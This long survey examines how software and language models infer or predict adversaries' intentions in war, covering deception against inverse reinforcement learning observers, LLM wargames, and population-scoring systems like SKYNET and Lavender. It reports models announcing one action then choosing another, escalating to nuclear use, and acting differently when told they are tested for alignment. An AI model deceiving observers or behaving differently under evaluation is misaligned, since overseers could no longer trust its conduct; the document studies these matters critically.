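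### Choosing actions to mislead an observer

*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well deception works against inverse reinforcement learning and what the deceiver gives up by using it. DARPA and the US Office of Naval Research helped fund the work. The experiments simulated five agents defending a computer network. In the simplest version, one agent was real and four were decoys. At each step, an agent was in one of four conditions, from normal to fully breached, and could wait, defend or reset itself. An observer recorded 500 runs of 500 steps, used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what the agents valued, and attacked the one that seemed most important.

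The deceiver plans by deciding how often each combination of condition and action should occur. An honest planner picks the frequencies that earn the most reward. Kim and colleagues added a term for deception, with a weight w that sets how much it matters:

Diversionary: maximise reward + w × (difference from the honest frequencies)²

Targeted: maximise reward − w × (difference from a chosen set of false frequencies)²

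In diversionary deception, the deceiver acts differently from an honest planner so that the observer reaches some wrong conclusion. In targeted deception, the deceiver acts in a way that supports one particular wrong conclusion, such as that decoy number two is the real agent. In equivocal deception, the deceiver tries to make the real agent and a decoy look equally important.

The table shows each method's results against an observer that used a neural network. The results for each method are at the lowest weight at which Kim and colleagues judged it to work.

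| | Times in 100 that the observer picked the real agent | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| No deception | 99 or 100 | None |
| Diversionary | 0 | Under 2% |
| Targeted | 0 | 0.1% or less |
| Equivocal | 36 | 0.02% or less |

Under targeted deception, the observer picked the chosen decoy all 100 times. Random guessing would have found the real agent about 20 times, so the observer did worse than chance. But more deception sometimes worked less well. When the weight on diversionary deception rose from 0.4 to 0.9, the observer found the real agent 42 times.

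The deceiver may have given up so little reward largely because of the set-up. The decoys earned only 1 per cent of the real agent's reward, so the deceiver could change their behaviour and lose almost nothing. Real decoys take fuel, crews and time. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, notes that convincing an observer of a false goal often requires giving up real reward in the short term. The observer was also easy to deceive because it did not account for the possibility of deception. Kim and colleagues did not test observers that expect deception, leaving that to future work.

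*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, published in War on the Rocks, describes a case from the war in Ukraine in which people deceived other people. The soldier who wrote it worked in a command post at Pokrovsk in January 2025 and later founded a company that makes decoys. The command post did not know whether Russian troops had taken a certain trench, so the soldier pretended over the radio to be inside it and called for help, knowing that the Russians were listening. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming out of a bunker to check. The lie had changed the enemy's behaviour, which showed who held the trench. The soldier proposes that deception could affect automated classifiers in a similar way, but says that nobody observed this there.

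### Reasoning about what the other side expects

The natural response is to include deception in the model. In the aircraft example, the software can treat "attacker who imitates transit" as another type of pilot and give it a probability. If half of attackers imitate transit, the answer is 13 per cent, as the table shows. The right share is hard to find because it depends on what the attackers think the defenders will conclude.

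Nested reasoning is an attempt to calculate this. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) defines it in levels. At level 0, a crew has beliefs only about physical facts, such as where the aircraft is. At level 1, it also has beliefs about the pilot, whom it models as having beliefs only about physical facts. At level 2, the crew models the pilot as also having beliefs about the crew, and so on. No computer can handle an infinite series of such beliefs, so designers have to stop at some level.

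Even a few levels require a lot of computation. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) estimates that software considering M possible models of the opponent at each of ℓ levels has to solve roughly M^ℓ planning problems. With ten models per level, that is about 100 problems for two levels and about 10,000 for four. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) found the same exponential growth, but cites experiments in which people used only a few levels. A shallow model may therefore be enough to predict a pilot acting in seconds, though an enemy staff with weeks to prepare could reason through more levels.

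One side can sometimes use measurements to estimate what the other believes about it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a drone that probes an enemy radar. The drone's side knows where the drone is and watches how the radar reacts. From this it estimates where the enemy thinks the drone is and how good the radar is.

If a system stops at any level of reasoning about its opponent, an opponent who reasons one level further can exploit it. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with a simulated bargaining game in *ℵ-IPOMDP*. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of some money, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to decide whether the sender is self-interested or makes offers at random. Refusing a self-interested sender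 can bring a better offer next time, but refusing a random one has no benefit, so the receiver does best to accept every offer from a random sender.

A more sophisticated sender can simulate the receiver's reasoning. It opens with a generous offer, which a self-interested sender would hardly ever make, and the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any offer, so the low ones do not count against the receiver's conclusion. The sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected. More rounds of the same inference would not have helped, because the possibilities the receiver considered did not include a sender who was pretending.

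### Suspicion and its price

A receiver that cannot understand a deception may still notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues gave their receiver two checks, one comparing the pattern of offers with the patterns each known type of sender would produce, and the other comparing the money received with the money expected. If the sender fails these checks for every known type, the receiver stops relying on its model and refuses all further offers. Even though the sender knew exactly how the checks worked, it had to make more varied and more generous offers to pass them.

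Stricter checks also rejected senders who really were random, which cost the receiver money. In war, the equivalent of a random sender is a civilian whose behaviour is odd for no hostile reason. A receiver who refuses an offer loses only a few coins. But for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, Alon and colleagues recommend assuming that an unknown opponent will do the most harm it can. A ship's crew that followed this rule would treat any aircraft it could not explain as an attacker, even if, like Flight 655, it had only failed to answer warnings.

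An observer can also learn from experience. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated traveller made 400 trips across a grid with five possible destinations. The observer saw roughly the first half of each route, guessed the destination, and then learned the answer. A traveller who used a fixed style of deception did well at first, but the observer soon learned to recognise it. Adjusting the route after every trip did not solve the problem, because each adjustment responded to an observer that had since improved. The most successful traveller planned for how the observer would learn. It stayed hard to predict throughout, though its routes were slightly longer. In another version, pirates chased the traveller to the predicted destination. Captures became more frequent whichever method the traveller used, but they rose more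 slowly with this one.

The observer learned the true destination after every trip, and the traveller learned what the observer had guessed. In war, a defender may never learn the attacker's true goal, and an attacker rarely sees the defender's estimate of it. It is hard to say which side would lose more from this, but the defender would have fewer chances to discover that a reassuring pattern was no longer reliable.

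Military researchers have long known about this problem. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes RAID, a DARPA programme that began in 2004 and aimed to predict the actions of irregular fighters in cities. RAID was also meant to search for deception, partly by working out which explanation would benefit the enemy most if friendly forces accepted it. Kott and Ownby also warned that an enemy might use the software's pattern recognition to deceive its users. Considering which explanation benefits the enemy is useful, but it cannot settle a case alone, because an attacker flying straight and an airliner captain both want the crew to believe that their aircraft is harmless.

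Pareschi (2026), in *Analytic Abduction*, would have the software delay its conclusion, because an adversary who can model the analyst can exploit an early commitment to one explanation. Pareschi's system keeps several explanations open, shows how plausible each is, and lists the evidence that would decide between them. It settles on the leading explanation only when that explanation passes a threshold, which users set higher when a mistake would be more serious. This would suit an investigation of a cyberattack that lasts for weeks. The captain of the Vincennes had only minutes, and people could also have died if he had waited. The system can consider only the causes its designers put in its library, or combinations of them, so a new kind of trick could still defeat it.

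### Misreading people who are not deceiving anyone

Inference from actions can fail even when nobody is trying to mislead. A convoy may drive to a village at night to prepare an attack, collect wounded people, or avoid the heat, and the drive could look the same in each case. Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse this ambiguity mathematically in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under the usual models of behaviour, many different rewards lead to exactly the same choices, so an observer cannot tell them apart even with unlimited observations of those choices. This may be harmless while circumstances stay the same, but if a road closes, for example, explanations that had fitted equally well can imply different actions.

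More information about the convoy, such as what it is carrying, would narrow the possibilities. A wrong model of how people choose is harder to fix. Most methods assume that each step of delay reduces a reward's value to people by a constant percentage, and that people are indifferent to risk. Psychologists have found that both assumptions are often wrong. Suppose someone passes up 10 points now for a prize ten steps away. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10 per cent, the prize must be worth at least 29 points to that person. If the figure is 5 per cent, 17 points would be enough. An observer who assumes the wrong rate will misjudge how much the person wants the prize.

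Skalse and Abate prove that the error can be much worse than this. With the standard models, even a tiny mistake about the discount rate, or about how actions change the world, can produce an inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. This is the worst case, and typical errors may be smaller. Experiments they cite found that wrong models of behaviour caused large errors and that better models reduced them. Skalse and Abate conclude that people should use the method cautiously and test the rewards it infers.

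Software can make a simpler version of this mistake by treating fear as a sign of guilt. Suppose that 2 per cent of the cars approaching a checkpoint carry weapons, and 80 per cent of those turn back when the driver sees soldiers. If the software assumes that only 2 per cent of unarmed drivers would turn back, since they have nothing to hide, it will calculate a 45 per cent chance that a car that turns back is carrying weapons. If 10 per cent of unarmed drivers actually turn back because soldiers frighten them, the correct figure is 14 per cent. The software will make this mistake most often where people have the most reason to fear soldiers.

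Habit and error can also look like purpose. A man who stops at one house every evening may be reporting to a commander or visiting his mother, and a driver who circles a base may be lost. Kott and Ownby acknowledged that CADET, an earlier planning tool for US Army ground operations, took no account of emotion, human error or deception. It also did not look ahead, and it used rules to generate enemy reactions, such as shelling one unit as it passed through another's lines. Nine officers graded CADET's plans and those of human staff without knowing which were which. CADET's plans scored 4.2 out of 10 on average and the staff's scored 4.4, and none of the officers felt that CADET's plans took too little account of the enemy. A plan can evidently satisfy experts even when the tool that made it barely models the people on the other side.

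The standard model also leaves out relationships. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* points out that if two people share several dishes, the model explains this by what each of them wants to eat. The paper proposes adding their relationship as a reason for acting. An observer who ignores relationships may conclude that a man who drives a fighter home supports the fighter's cause, when he is doing it because they are cousins.

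## Language models that predict how people will decide

Inverse planning software can consider only the goals, beliefs and relationships that its designers put into it. A language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given, and its designers do not have to specify these things in advance. A staff officer can describe an enemy general to it in plain English and ask what the general will do.

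An officer could ask a language model about a general's decision in three ways. "Will the general withdraw from the town this week?" asks for a prediction about one person, which can later be checked against what happens. "You are the general. What are your orders?" asks the model to play that person, perhaps over many turns against other players. "What should a commander do here?" asks the model to recommend a decision. The three tasks are easy to confuse because the answer to all of them may be "withdraw". But a model could correctly predict that a stubborn general will stay, even though it would recommend withdrawing. Another could imitate the general's way of speaking perfectly and still give orders the general never would. Doing well at one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well at the others.

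### Finding liars in recorded games

Predicting what people will do is easier if you know what they are hiding. *MISID* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can detect what people are hiding in public videos of games in which players have secret roles, deceive each other and vote people out. The dataset contains about nine hours of video, divided into 3,962 segments of speech by 15 people. A game lasts 375 turns on average, so the evidence that exposes a lie may have come hundreds of turns earlier.

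A model gets full marks for naming a player's exact role and part marks for naming only the right side. Its answer on whether the player lied is marked right or wrong. Hidden intentions have no single correct wording, so a second language model grades the first model's explanation of them for its facts and logic. The second model caps that mark if the first was wrong about the player's role or whether the player lied.

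| Judgement | Best score, out of 100 | Average of text-only models | Score for always giving the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 89 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 82 | 71 |
| Subjective or objective statement | 94 (Qwen3.5-Plus) | 87 | 82 |
| Role | 65 (DeepSeek-R1) | 45 | – |
| Lie or truth | 62 (Grok-4-Fast) | 44 | 55 |
| Hidden intention | 50 (Gemini 3 Flash) | 34 | – |

The last column assumes that the test had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. The models were good at judging what players showed openly, though a program that called everyone calm would also have scored 71 on emotion. On lies, the average model did worse than a coin toss. Many of the published scores are exact multiples of one twenty-sixth, which suggests that the test had only about 26 cases, so even the best score may mean little. On a test that size, Grok-4-Fast, which came first, would have got 16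 right, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in second place, 15.

Three models took the test both with video and with text that described the players' behaviour, and all three were worse at identifying roles with video. Lin and colleagues found that video models often ignored what was on screen and invented visual details that fitted the speaker's words. A model that does this will tend to find supporting evidence for a lie. The average score for hidden intentions rose from 34 to 43 when the text-only models had to work from separate descriptions of picture and sound, look up relevant earlier events and set out their evidence before answering.

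Language models drafted the labels used for scoring and four people checked them, so some of the models' mistakes may remain. The study doesn't report how well people do at the task, and they may also find these lies hard to spot. Newer models may do better. But MISID tests whether models can identify what players are concealing now, and predicting their next move would require further inference.

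### Experts and models in the same crisis

Armed forces have long used wargames, in which people make decisions in an invented conflict, to study how a crisis might develop. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran one with 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. The game began with a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Each team advised the US president over two moves, choosing from 21 actions such as holding fire or using a new AI weapon. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then played the same game. For each simulated team, the model generated a discussion among six imaginary experts and the decisions they reached.

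GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. "About as often" means only that chance could explain the difference, a lenient standard with only 48 human teams. Even a perfect match would not show that a model could predict what a particular team would do. If half of the human teams and half of the simulated teams fire, the totals agree, but the simulation may still fail to predict which human teams will fire.

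Lamparth and colleagues also tested whether the models could play particular kinds of people. They described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in choices between the two kinds of team. The simulated experts also rarely disagreed, even when told to discuss the options until they agreed.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Groups of students at American universities had played countries or organisations in four crisis exercises, and the models were given the same briefings and options. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent of the time in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched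 the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

Agreement may have fallen partly because the wildfire exercise, where it was highest, had only one round and so is missing from the second-round figures. It is also unclear what a good score would be, because Solopova and colleagues do not report how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first.

### Models playing leaders against each other

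In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) recorded the models' predictions and choices separately. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

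The 30 possible actions had values from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, though the models saw only descriptions in words. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's action by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. An error of 85 points is large at the low end of the scale, where it exceeds the gap between pulling back to the starting line (0) and a major conventional operation (80). Near the top, it is smaller than the gap between a threat of strategic nuclear attack (850) and a final warning (950).

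The forecasts failed most seriously in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 usually acted with restraint, and its opponents came to forecast it, but GPT-5.2 escalated sharply when it was about to lose at the deadline. Before the last turn of one game, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional effort because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it announced. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign instead, and the game's rule for random accidents turned this into all-out nuclear war. Claude was the best forecaster in the open-ended games and won all six that it played against other models, but it won only two of its six games with a deadline.

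At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when losing. The rules must have contributed, because the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states, and say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the source of such escalation is still unknown.

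All the opponents were language models, so the forecasts show how well models predict each other. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that such games provide data on language models but not on the human behaviour behind conflict.

Payne's games also tested role-play, though this was not their main purpose. One leader's profile described a cautious intellectual who worried about his image, and the other described an unpredictable man fond of dramatic gestures. Each model kept its own style whichever leader it played. Payne takes this as evidence that the models were not simply repeating the Cold War. It is also a concern for a staff that wants a model to stand in for a particular leader, because the model seems to have influenced the decisions more than the leader's profile did.

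### Isolating a model's own choices

A conjoint experiment can measure how each feature of a situation affects a model's own choices by varying several features in every possible combination. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, told GPT-4o mini that it led a country and asked how willing it was to intervene militarily, from 0 to 100. Seven factors, including the chance of victory, support at home and civilian deaths, each had a high and a low setting, which gave 2⁷ = 128 versions of each of five scenarios. The same prompt can produce different answers, so Chupilkin ran every version 100 times, for 64,000 answers.

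Every combination appears equally often, so the other factors cancel out:

Effect of a factor = average score when it is high − average score when it is low

High support at home raised the score by about 26 points. This result describes GPT-4o mini's choices in these scenarios. A researcher would need evidence about a real president to learn how much that president cares about public opinion.

### When a staff treats simulated opponents as forecasts

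If a staff runs a simulated enemy commander 1,000 times and it orders a blockade in 300 of the runs, the staff might report a 30 per cent chance of a blockade, with a margin of error of about three points. That margin covers only the random variation between runs of one model with one prompt. A million runs would make the margin tiny, but the model would be no more accurate in predicting what the real commander will do.

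Simulated commanders may also vary less than real ones. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which models reproduced the overall pattern of human choices but became more deterministic as they became more capable. If nine in ten simulated commanders retreat when only six in ten real ones would, the staff will prepare too little for the four in ten who would not. The behaviour of the imaginary sociopaths in Lamparth's game suggests that adding personality descriptions may not solve this. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how strange people are, individually and in groups.

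Models do give varied answers, but often for reasons unrelated to the situation they are asked about. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by a Washington policy institute and the company Scale AI, put 9,514 questions about nuclear policy to eight models, five times each. On questions about how far to escalate, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in some runs and chose neither in others. The researchers changed only the order of the options between runs. Military staff could easily mistake this noise for a difference between cautious and reckless commanders.

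Small changes in wording can also have large effects. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested 20 models with and without a sentence in the prompt saying that they were being tested for alignment with human values. The sentence reduced their average willingness to start a war from 21 to 7 out of 100. It also changed their apparent priorities. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 with it.

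Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that language also affected whether models launched a nuclear strike. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised a nuclear-armed country that was level in a contest for resources with a rival that had no nuclear weapons. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Staff who simulated one government in Japanese and another in English could mistake an effect of translation for a difference in national policy.

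GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in three of these studies. It chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' questions about escalation. In Payne's games with deadlines, it used tactical nuclear weapons at some point in every game. It launched in 93 to 100 per cent of Touchent's runs, where a strike guaranteed victory and the other side could not retaliate. The figures are not directly comparable, because a game contains many decisions, but staff who had seen only one of the studies would have a poor idea of what the model might do in the others.

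A record of real decisions would help a military staff choose between simulations, but almost no such record exists for the most important questions. No two great powers have fought a nuclear war, and governments keep many of their deliberations secret. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers or human responses to compare with the models' answers. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) partly checks its simulations by comparing simulated actions with what governments did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. This comparison can show whether a model escalates far more often than governments have, but it is a weaker test of prediction because the models' training data probably describes many of those disputes and how they ended.

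A better test would record the model's forecasts before people decide and score them afterwards. A military staff could run this test in its own exercises, with officers playing the opponents. The test should also compare the model with a simple rule, such as predicting that each officer will repeat their last move. Good results would justify some confidence in the model's forecasts of those officers in that kind of exercise, but enemy commanders might behave differently.

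### Exploring options cheaply

A simulation can be useful without being a good forecast. Human wargames are expensive, slow to organise and need experts who are usually busy. Lamparth and colleagues point out that language models could play far more games, which would let governments try more ways of deterring an opponent or avoiding accidental escalation. If a plan fails in one run in 1,000 because the enemy closes a particular port, planners can check that weakness themselves. They can look for an alternative without knowing how likely the enemy is to close the port.

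Predicting decisions with a language model works best when people can verify the result independently. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that in open-ended games, a language model may determine both what a player attempts and what results. It could then generate an unlikely attack and also generate its success. Matlin argues that such games should not inform military planning without a safety case that others can audit, and that their proper use today is to test AI systems that might influence decisions. Payne is more optimistic about using these games to study crises, provided researchers first calibrate the models against known patterns of human reasoning.

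The models may also produce fewer new ideas than the number of runs suggests. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "none of the above" added and asked for an alternative. The models chose it in 40 of 136 answers, but their alternatives mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A planner might still find a useful combination among these, but an enemy who relies on surprise may choose something that none of the simulated commanders considered.

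## Scoring people as members of an armed group

Military staff trying to predict an enemy commander usually know a fair amount about that person, but much less about the thousands who may serve under the commander, whom they often cannot name. Software can search for these people by comparing them with known members of the group. Developers extract features, which are measurable facts about the known members' phones, contacts and movements, and the software scores everyone else by how closely they match.

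### Signature strikes and SKYNET

Before software scored people, analysts judged whether they behaved like militants. From about 2008, the United States carried out "signature strikes" in Pakistan. These were drone attacks on people whose names it did not know but whose behaviour matched a pattern it associated with militants. Men with rifles loading a truck near the Afghan border might fit such a pattern, though many civilians there also carried rifles. The US government did not publish the patterns, so outsiders could not check how often people who were not militants matched them.

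The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, worked on automating a similar search. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, describes how staff asked whether they could use the phones of a handful of known couriers to find others. They scanned about 55 million selectors (identifiers such as phone numbers) that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left the region. They looked for strangers who used their phones in similar ways to the couriers, rather than following calls outwards from the couriers' phones. Another set of slides, The Intercept's *SKYNET*, lists habits the programme searched for, such as frequently changing SIM cards or switching the phone off, and receiving calls but making none.

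The NSA team tested a random forest, a program that combines the answers of many decision trees. When they set it to miss half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other phones, and extra training examples cut that to 0.008 per cent. Across 55 million selectors, the first rate would produce about 99,000 false alarms and the second about 4,400. If 1,000 of the selectors belonged to couriers (an invented figure), the program would find 500 of them, and about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong even at the lower rate.

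The NSA slides label Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera reporter who had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, as a member of a terrorist group. Zaidan has denied this, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. A reporter who goes to meet militants may well have travel patterns similar to those of their couriers.

It is unclear whether a SKYNET score ever led to a strike. The slides call their findings preliminary and describe a search for couriers, whom an intelligence agency might prefer to follow rather than kill. A commentary summarised in Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* suggests that the scores may have been used to kill people. It cites a 2014 statement by a former director of both the CIA and the NSA that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records about calls. The statement is good evidence that phone records informed strikes, but it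 does not show that SKYNET scores did. The NSA did not answer when SPYSCAPE asked whether it still used the programme. A lawsuit by Bilal Abdul Kareem, a New Yorker who believed that the United States was trying to kill him, might have revealed more about how the country chose targets. The government argued that disclosure would expose state secrets, and the judge dismissed the case.

### How Lavender reportedly worked

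The evidence that an army used scores to choose people to kill is much stronger for Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, drew on the accounts of six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets.

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and staff gathered evidence on each one by hand. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. It had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who they were. Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set the score above which someone became a potential target.

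At first, Lavender only assisted analysts. *'Lavender'* (AI Incident Database, 2024), a copy of most of the article, includes the officers' account of how that changed. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked, and judged that it had marked 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or the reasons for a score. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. A senior officer called B. spent about 20 seconds on each target. Because the army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, B. checked that the person was a man, and hearing a voice was usually enough to confirm this.

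The tracking software Where's Daddy? then alerted officers when a marked man came home, so that the air force could bomb the house. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior member it targeted, so if a man was wrongly marked, the strike could kill his whole family as well.

The 37,000 were potential targets, and the article does not establish how many of them the army attacked. The officers also differed about how long the mass bombing of junior members lasted. One of them, E., said it took place only in the first week or two, but the others said the army approved the automatic use of the lists at about that time.

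Nobody outside the Israeli military seems to have seen Lavender's list of features. The examples people usually give, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses, come from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the commander of Israel's signals-intelligence Unit 8200. The book describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender. Sariel wrote that people would choose the features at first and the machine would later find its own. If Lavender works this way, even its developers may struggle to explain why a particular man scored 85.

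### Learning from an incomplete list

In a February 2023 talk, the head of AI at Unit 8200, identified as Col. Yoav, described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that Israel first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology, positive-unlabelled learning. The training data contain some people labelled as members and many more with no label. Most of the unlabelled people are civilians, but some are undiscovered members, and the software has no examples of confirmed civilians to learn from.

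Woodcock and Rehak (2026) describe the same method in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender. They list phone locations, camera footage, payments and family ties among the data that Israel can combine.

Scores from this method are hard to interpret. The software can estimate what share of people with certain features are on the list of known members. Turning that into the share who are members requires another number, the proportion of all members who are on the list:

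P(member | features) = P(on the list | features) ÷ P(on the list | member)

Suppose 20 per cent of people with a certain pattern of calls are on the list. If the list contains a quarter of all members, 80 per cent of the people with that pattern are members; if it contains half, 40 per cent are. An army that does not know who the junior members are can only guess what share of all members the list contains.

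The formula also assumes that everyone on the list is a member and that the listed members are typical of the rest. The second assumption is doubtful for a system meant to find junior members, because people already known to intelligence staff are more likely to be senior or careless with their phones. They may not resemble a 19-year-old who joined last month.

### The denial and later evidence

The Israeli military rejects the officers' account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. Under its rules, an analyst must identify each target and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it before a commander decides whether to strike. A person's inclusion in the database cannot be the only basis for an attack. In a reply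 to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one.

Both accounts of the procedure could be partly true, because the military describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did during a particular period. Someone who had listened to a voice for 20 seconds could still have recorded that a person examined the target.

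The military's denial that it uses a system to predict who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with Col. Yoav's 2023 talk. He emphasised that people make the final decisions, but he also described ranking people by their resemblance to known militants and choosing a threshold. He did not name Lavender, so he may have been describing a different tool. Even so, the military would still have had a system that predicted who was a terrorist, unless it had stopped using it by the time of the denial.

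Later reporting has added more witnesses than technical detail. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) found that Israel routinely ran its AI systems with as little as 80 per cent confidence that a target was legitimate, and also described a 20-second review. An article in the London Review of Books reports that its author's own sources confirmed that Lavender was widely used. In 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary based on interviews with 24 disguised Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff. According to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026), the interviewees describe widespread use of AI to gather intelligence on potential targets, much of it faulty.

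The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film does not independently verify the testimony, and that its makers gave the military no chance to respond before publication. It adds that the 24 people discuss different subjects, so they do not all corroborate one another. The Guardian, which produced the film, stands by it. The newspaper said in a statement quoted in Arab News' *'NAZA' team spoke to more than 100 sources for film* that the reporting also drew on leaked classified documents and interviews with more than 100 people familiar with Israeli military systems.

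These accounts make it likely that Israel used Lavender widely, but they provide much less evidence of how accurate it was. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the Israeli military opens its systems to them. *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) also found the reporting limited and difficult to verify. The military has not published a test of the system.

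### When members are rare

Even a fairly accurate system will mark many civilians if it scores a whole population. Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 of whom belong to an armed group, and a system finds 90 per cent of the members. The table shows what happens if it also marks 1 per cent or 5 per cent of the 970,000 non-members. All the numbers are invented.

| | 1% of non-members marked | 5% of non-members marked |
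|---|---|---|
| Members marked | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Non-members marked | 9,700 | 48,500 |
| Total marked | 36,700 | 75,500 |
| Precision | 74% | 36% |

If the system wrongly marks 5 per cent of civilians as members of the group, almost two thirds of the people it marks are civilians, even though it also marks nearly all of the actual members. This is because civilians outnumber members by more than 32 to one.

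The total of 36,700 is close to the 37,000 reported for Lavender only by coincidence, and the table is not evidence of Lavender's real precision. Measuring the share of non-members a system marks requires a large group of people known not to be members, which positive-unlabelled training data do not contain.

### What a 10 per cent error rate could mean

The officers Abraham interviewed said that Lavender made errors in about 10 per cent of cases. This figure could mean several things, with very different consequences. The next table uses the same invented territory and again assumes that the system finds 90 per cent of the members.

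| What "10 per cent" refers to | Non-members marked | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Marked people who are not members | 3,000 | 90% |
| Non-members whom the system marks | 97,000 | 22% |
| All adults whom the system puts in the wrong group | 97,000 | 22% |
| Members whom the system misses | Could be any number | Could be any figure |

In the third row, the system makes 100,000 mistakes, of which 3,000 are missed members and the rest are civilians wrongly marked.

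The article supports the meaning in the first row, because staff took their sample from people the system had already marked. If 10 per cent of 37,000 marked people were not members, the system wrongly marked 3,700. In the invented territory, a system that found nine members in ten could reach 90 per cent precision only if it marked no more than about one non-member in 320. Lavender may have been that accurate, but a single check of several hundred people is weak evidence that it was.

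The sample size is a fairly small problem, since the margin of error with 300 people would be about three percentage points. A bigger problem is that the result applies only to the threshold in use when staff took the sample. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold. Andersin explains that in facial recognition, a lower threshold misses fewer true matches but accepts more false ones.

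Suppose that 20,000 people score above 80, and 90 per cent of them are members. Officers then lower the threshold to 70, which adds 17,000 people, of whom only 60 per cent are members. The longer list contains 8,800 civilians, and its precision is 76 per cent. An officer who still believed that 90 per cent were members would overestimate the share of members on the whole list, and would overestimate it even more among the people just added.

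A score of 80 means an 80 per cent chance of membership only if the system is calibrated. The same condition applies to the 80 per cent confidence that The National reported.

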